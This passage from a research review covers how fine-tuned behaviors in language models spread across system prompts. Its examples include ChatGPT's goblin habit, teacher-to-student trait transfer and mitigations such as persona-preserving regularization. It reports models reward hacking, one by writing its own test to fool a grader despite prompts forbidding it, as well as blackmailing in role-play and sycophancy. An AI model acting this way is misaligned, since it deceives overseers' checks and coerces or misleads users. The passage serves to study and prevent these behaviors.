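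To measure closeness, they ran each original model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its internal vector at the last token. They then took the cosine distance between this average and the one for no system prompt. Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness, averaging 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama across the four behaviors. The distance is a useful predictor that can be measured before fine-tuning, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained in Qwen and about two-thirds in Llama.

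To test causation, the researchers first changed the distance between prompts by training the model to answer web texts under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it would under another prompt. They then taught the model a behavior under the mentor prompt and measured how narrow the behavior was.

| Preliminary training | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
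| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| A different prompt answers like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default persona gave the lowest narrowness for all three behaviors, which is good evidence that closeness matters. The control in the bottom row hardly moved the mentor prompt, but the narrowness of sycophancy still fell by 9 points, so extra training has some effect of its own. Goblin mentions remained mostly tied to the mentor prompt even when its distance was almost zero.

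Earlier fine-tuning can have the same effect by accident. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts, the sycophancy had an average narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. How far a behavior spreads can therefore depend on earlier training, even if it was unrelated.

### Tokens that every conversation shares

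A chat template surrounds the system prompt and the user's message with fixed tokens, including a short header that marks the start of the assistant's answer. Zhao and colleagues took models that had learned a behavior and restored the original model's activations at one layer, either over the system prompt or over this header.

Restoring the activity over the system prompt removed more of the behavior in models where it was narrow, while restoring the activity over the header removed more in models where it was broad. For example, restoring the activity over the header reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46% in a model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt. The experiment doesn't completely separate the two locations, because the header comes after the system prompt and the header's tokens can already carry information from the prompt.

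*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also connects emergent misalignment to template tokens that conversations share. Because these tokens are in every prompt, a behavior that attaches to them appears to have no cue. This could explain how training on bad medical advice leads to bad answers about world leadership, even if the two subjects are unrelated. The Persona Hierarchy Model adds the prediction that a system prompt far from the default will draw the behavior away from the shared tokens.

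Both ideas are compatible with the regression, in which the header would be another feature shared by training and test prompts. Contrast examples also contain the header but have normal answers, so they should make the header a poor basis for the trained behavior.

### Confining a behavior to one prompt

Zhao and colleagues used their account to design *persona-preserving regularization*, which adds a KL divergence from the original model to the loss. The penalty that kept bad medical advice within medicine did the same, but this one is measured with no system prompt, so it protects a persona instead of a set of subjects. The model can change freely under the training prompt but is penalized for any change in its default behavior.

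With this penalty, misalignment from financial advice almost stopped leaking to other prompts. Across the four cues in the earlier table, the rate under other prompts fell from 27.7–49.3% to 2.1–4.6%, while the average rate with the cue stayed about the same. Misalignment also fell under persona prompts that the penalty never covered, as expected if those personas share something with the default.

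Another version of the method replaces the penalty with examples of the original model's answers without a system prompt. These contrast examples worked about as well as the penalty. When Qwen learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, adding them lowered the reward hacking rate under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2% and raised it under the training prompt from 69.0% to 85.1%. The rise resembles homeopathic learning, although reward hacking was already common without the contrast examples.

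The penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on coding problems with a faulty grader that it could exploit by writing its own test. After ordinary training, it exploited the grader in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, including the one used in training. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached with ordinary training.

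Here the penalty prevented the behavior instead of confining it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only after the model has tried it, whereas supervised fine-tuning demonstrates it directly. The penalty discouraged the behavior in the default persona, which may have made the model less likely to try it at all.

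## Reports from deployed models

In the laboratory, researchers choose a behavior, train it and then look for it elsewhere. With commercial models, someone usually notices an odd habit first, and the company then has to find out which part of a long training process caused it.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit to a feature that let ChatGPT users choose a personality. The "Nerdy" option had a system prompt describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI encouraged this style with a reinforcement learning reward that happened to favor metaphors with creatures in them.

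OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

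The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 quoted lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI then found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It also compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

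OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees noticed the habit when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

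The case raises two separate questions: which words the habit covered, and whether it stayed with one personality.

| Evidence | Question it bears on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Words | How common each was before, and figures for other creatures |
| Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words | Words | How often each appeared, before and after |
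| Nerdy produced 66.7% of goblin mentions | Personalities | Its share before the reward |
| Mentions also grew in training samples without the Nerdy prompt | Personalities | The actual rates |
| GPT-5.5 never had Nerdy but used the words more than GPT-5.4 | Personalities | How much came from reused training data |

### One word or many creatures

The rise in "gremlin" looks like spillover from "goblin" to a related creature, but the reward audit covered both words together. If the reward favored creature metaphors in general, training acted on the whole category directly, and the rise can be explained without generalization from one creature to another. Separate reward scores for each creature would help distinguish spillover from direct training on the category.

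The two percentages also can't be compared without base rates. Suppose an earlier model used "goblin" 10 times per million answers and "gremlin" 40 times. A 175% rise would add 17.5 uses of "goblin" per million answers, while a 52% rise would add 20.8 uses of "gremlin". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends checking a suspect word against a baseline from the same genre. Here that would mean counting mentions of dragons, foxes and unicorns in equally playful answers.

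OpenAI's search of the GPT-5.5 training data is better evidence that more than one word was involved. The search found four additional tic words. It also found "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate. Because the tic words include "ogre" and "pigeon" but not "frog", they don't fit the category "mythical creatures" or the category "animals". They may all suit jokes about small nuisances, in which case the habit attached to a figure of speech more than to a kind of creature.

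Some of this grouping may predate the reward, which may then have amplified it. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "gremlin" in the blogger's chats from November 2024 and "goblin" from March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. Raccoons appeared too, but never trolls, ogres or pigeons, and the creatures seemed to come up only in casual conversation. This is one person's chat history, but OpenAI also allows that the habit may have started earlier.

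The wording of the Codex instruction is weak evidence about how broad the behavior is, because a company trying to stop a model from saying "goblin" has good reason to ban similar words as a precaution, whether or not the model overuses them.

Direct questions about goblins were a poor test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking GPT-5.5, with no system prompt, for a creature whose name starts with G. It answered "giraffe" all ten times. It also never mentioned goblins in ten replies about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. The post cited these results as evidence that the behavior did not come from training on human feedback. Shortly afterward, OpenAI published its explanation, which involved a reward. The model had a chance to talk about creatures in these tests, but little occasion to use one as a metaphor.

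### One personality or all of them

In OpenAI's traffic figures, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which implies that its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those from all other personalities. During training, however, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

Whether this counts as wide spread depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the share of answers that mention goblins rises from 1% to 10% among Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% among other answers. The increases are 9 and 0.09 percentage points, so the spillover ratio is 0.01. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is 1, because both rates grew tenfold. Most users would see no change, even though training had made the word ten times as likely in both kinds of answers.

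A single shift shared by all prompts would produce equal relative growth. A model gives each possible next word a score, and adding a fixed amount to the score for "goblin" multiplies the word's odds by the same factor in every prompt. A word that was rare without the Nerdy prompt would become more common but remain rare.

The released models show a less even pattern. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's chart. Mentions fell under Efficient and Professional. On a logarithmic scale, the spillover ratios relative to Nerdy are about 0.58 for Quirky and 0.35 for Friendly. The habit seems to have spread most to the personalities closest in style to Nerdy, much as the system prompt affected how far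 goblin mentions spread in the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained. But the two releases may differ in many other ways, and there is no version of GPT-5.4 trained without the reward for comparison.

Reused data makes the spread harder to interpret. Companies often train models on answers that earlier models wrote, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more outputs, some of which become training examples. If those examples lacked the Nerdy prompt, GPT-5.5 learned directly to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, without having to generalize across personalities. The growth OpenAI tracked during training is better evidence of generalization, though the company doesn't say how much generalization and reused data each contributed. Retraining GPT-5.5 without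 the reused answers would help distinguish their effects, but outsiders lack the data and weights to do this.

Some cases like this are also more likely to be noticed than others. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that people noticed the habit because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. If the reward had made the model slightly overconfident or changed how often it used its tools, users might never have complained. A habit that stays with the personality it was trained for is also less likely to be noticed. We therefore can't estimate from published cases how often trained habits spread in commercial models, even though each case may involve millions of conversations.

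### Traits passed on by a teacher model

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found very similar results on safety tests. Experiments on supervised fine-tuning can therefore provide some evidence about deployed Gemini models, although the company warns against assuming the same of other model families.

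In the June 2026 experiments described earlier, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on prompts from Olmo 3's training data and changed only the *teacher*, the model that wrote the answers. Date confusion (doubting that the year was 2026) and blackmail appeared when the teacher was a Gemini model but largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own data.

The researchers then looked for small sets of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Both traits showed the same pattern.

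| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Largely absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |

Google DeepMind interprets the blackmail as a result of role-play: Gemini tends to play along with a fictional role, and blackmails when the role offers an opportunity. A search of the training data for threats or extortion could therefore miss the examples responsible. Blackmail also had several possible sources. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to increase it.

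### Finding the examples responsible

A common way to trace a behavior to its source is to estimate what would happen if a particular training example were missing. In the Gemini results, this method would have missed the date prompts because deleting them had almost no effect, even though Gemini's answers to those prompts were enough to produce the trait on their own.

The persona selection model can explain this as the effect of a character that the remaining answers still support, but the linear coffee-maker example gives the same result without a character. Suppose a model learns hostility toward Tarrow and ten other brands. If the trainer deletes the Tarrow examples, the shared part of the brand vectors still produces a response of 0.94 for Tarrow. If the trainer instead keeps the Tarrow questions and replaces their answers with fair ones, the response is 0.

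In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Conmy repeated the blackmail experiment with publicly available models. The teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmailed almost every time, and the student was a large Nemotron model that did so in 4.7% of trials before training. Training on 20,000 of Gemma's answers raised the student's rate to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts barely changed the rate (26.2%), but replacing their answers with those of a better-behaved model reduced it to 8.7%. A smaller Qwen model learned almost no blackmail from the same teacher. Conmy did not try to reproduce date confusion, because a quick check found it in none of the possible teachers.

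A third trait, denying facts that the Chinese government censors, spread through training data that barely covered those subjects. Conmy trained a small Llama model on 20,000 examples of answers from a Qwen model that often denies such facts. A classifier flagged only 4 of the examples as sensitive. Trained without those 4, the Llama model still denied about 35% of documented facts on censored subjects, up from 1% before training. Adding 660 honest answers to questions about China lowered the rate to about 5%. Conmy suggests that answers about politics in general may have transmitted the trait, so the training data may have been more related to the censored subjects than the classifier's count indicates.

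Filtering works better when the source is narrow. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time in tests. The rate fell to zero when a language model chose 6,000 examples to remove, but only to 13.9% when the 6,000 were chosen at random.

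The same tools mostly failed on habits that arose from a broad sample of Olmo's fine-tuning data, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit was generally no better than removing a random 10%, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the habits, which suggests that the model had largely acquired them before fine-tuning. Even stripping the bold type from the training answers did not make the model use it less.

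Filtering can also fail when the student writes its own training answers and the teacher only guides the updates. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with a Llama model. When the researchers screened out bad answers before each update, 39.6% of the model's test answers were misaligned, compared with 39.3% when they did not.

OpenAI's filter targets creature words, which are easy to find. However, it keeps any playful answers in the same style that don't name a creature, and those might bring the habit back. Keeping the affected prompts and rewriting their answers in plainer language would probably be safer. OpenAI published its account before it had released a model trained entirely after the changes, so the account doesn't show whether filtering was enough.
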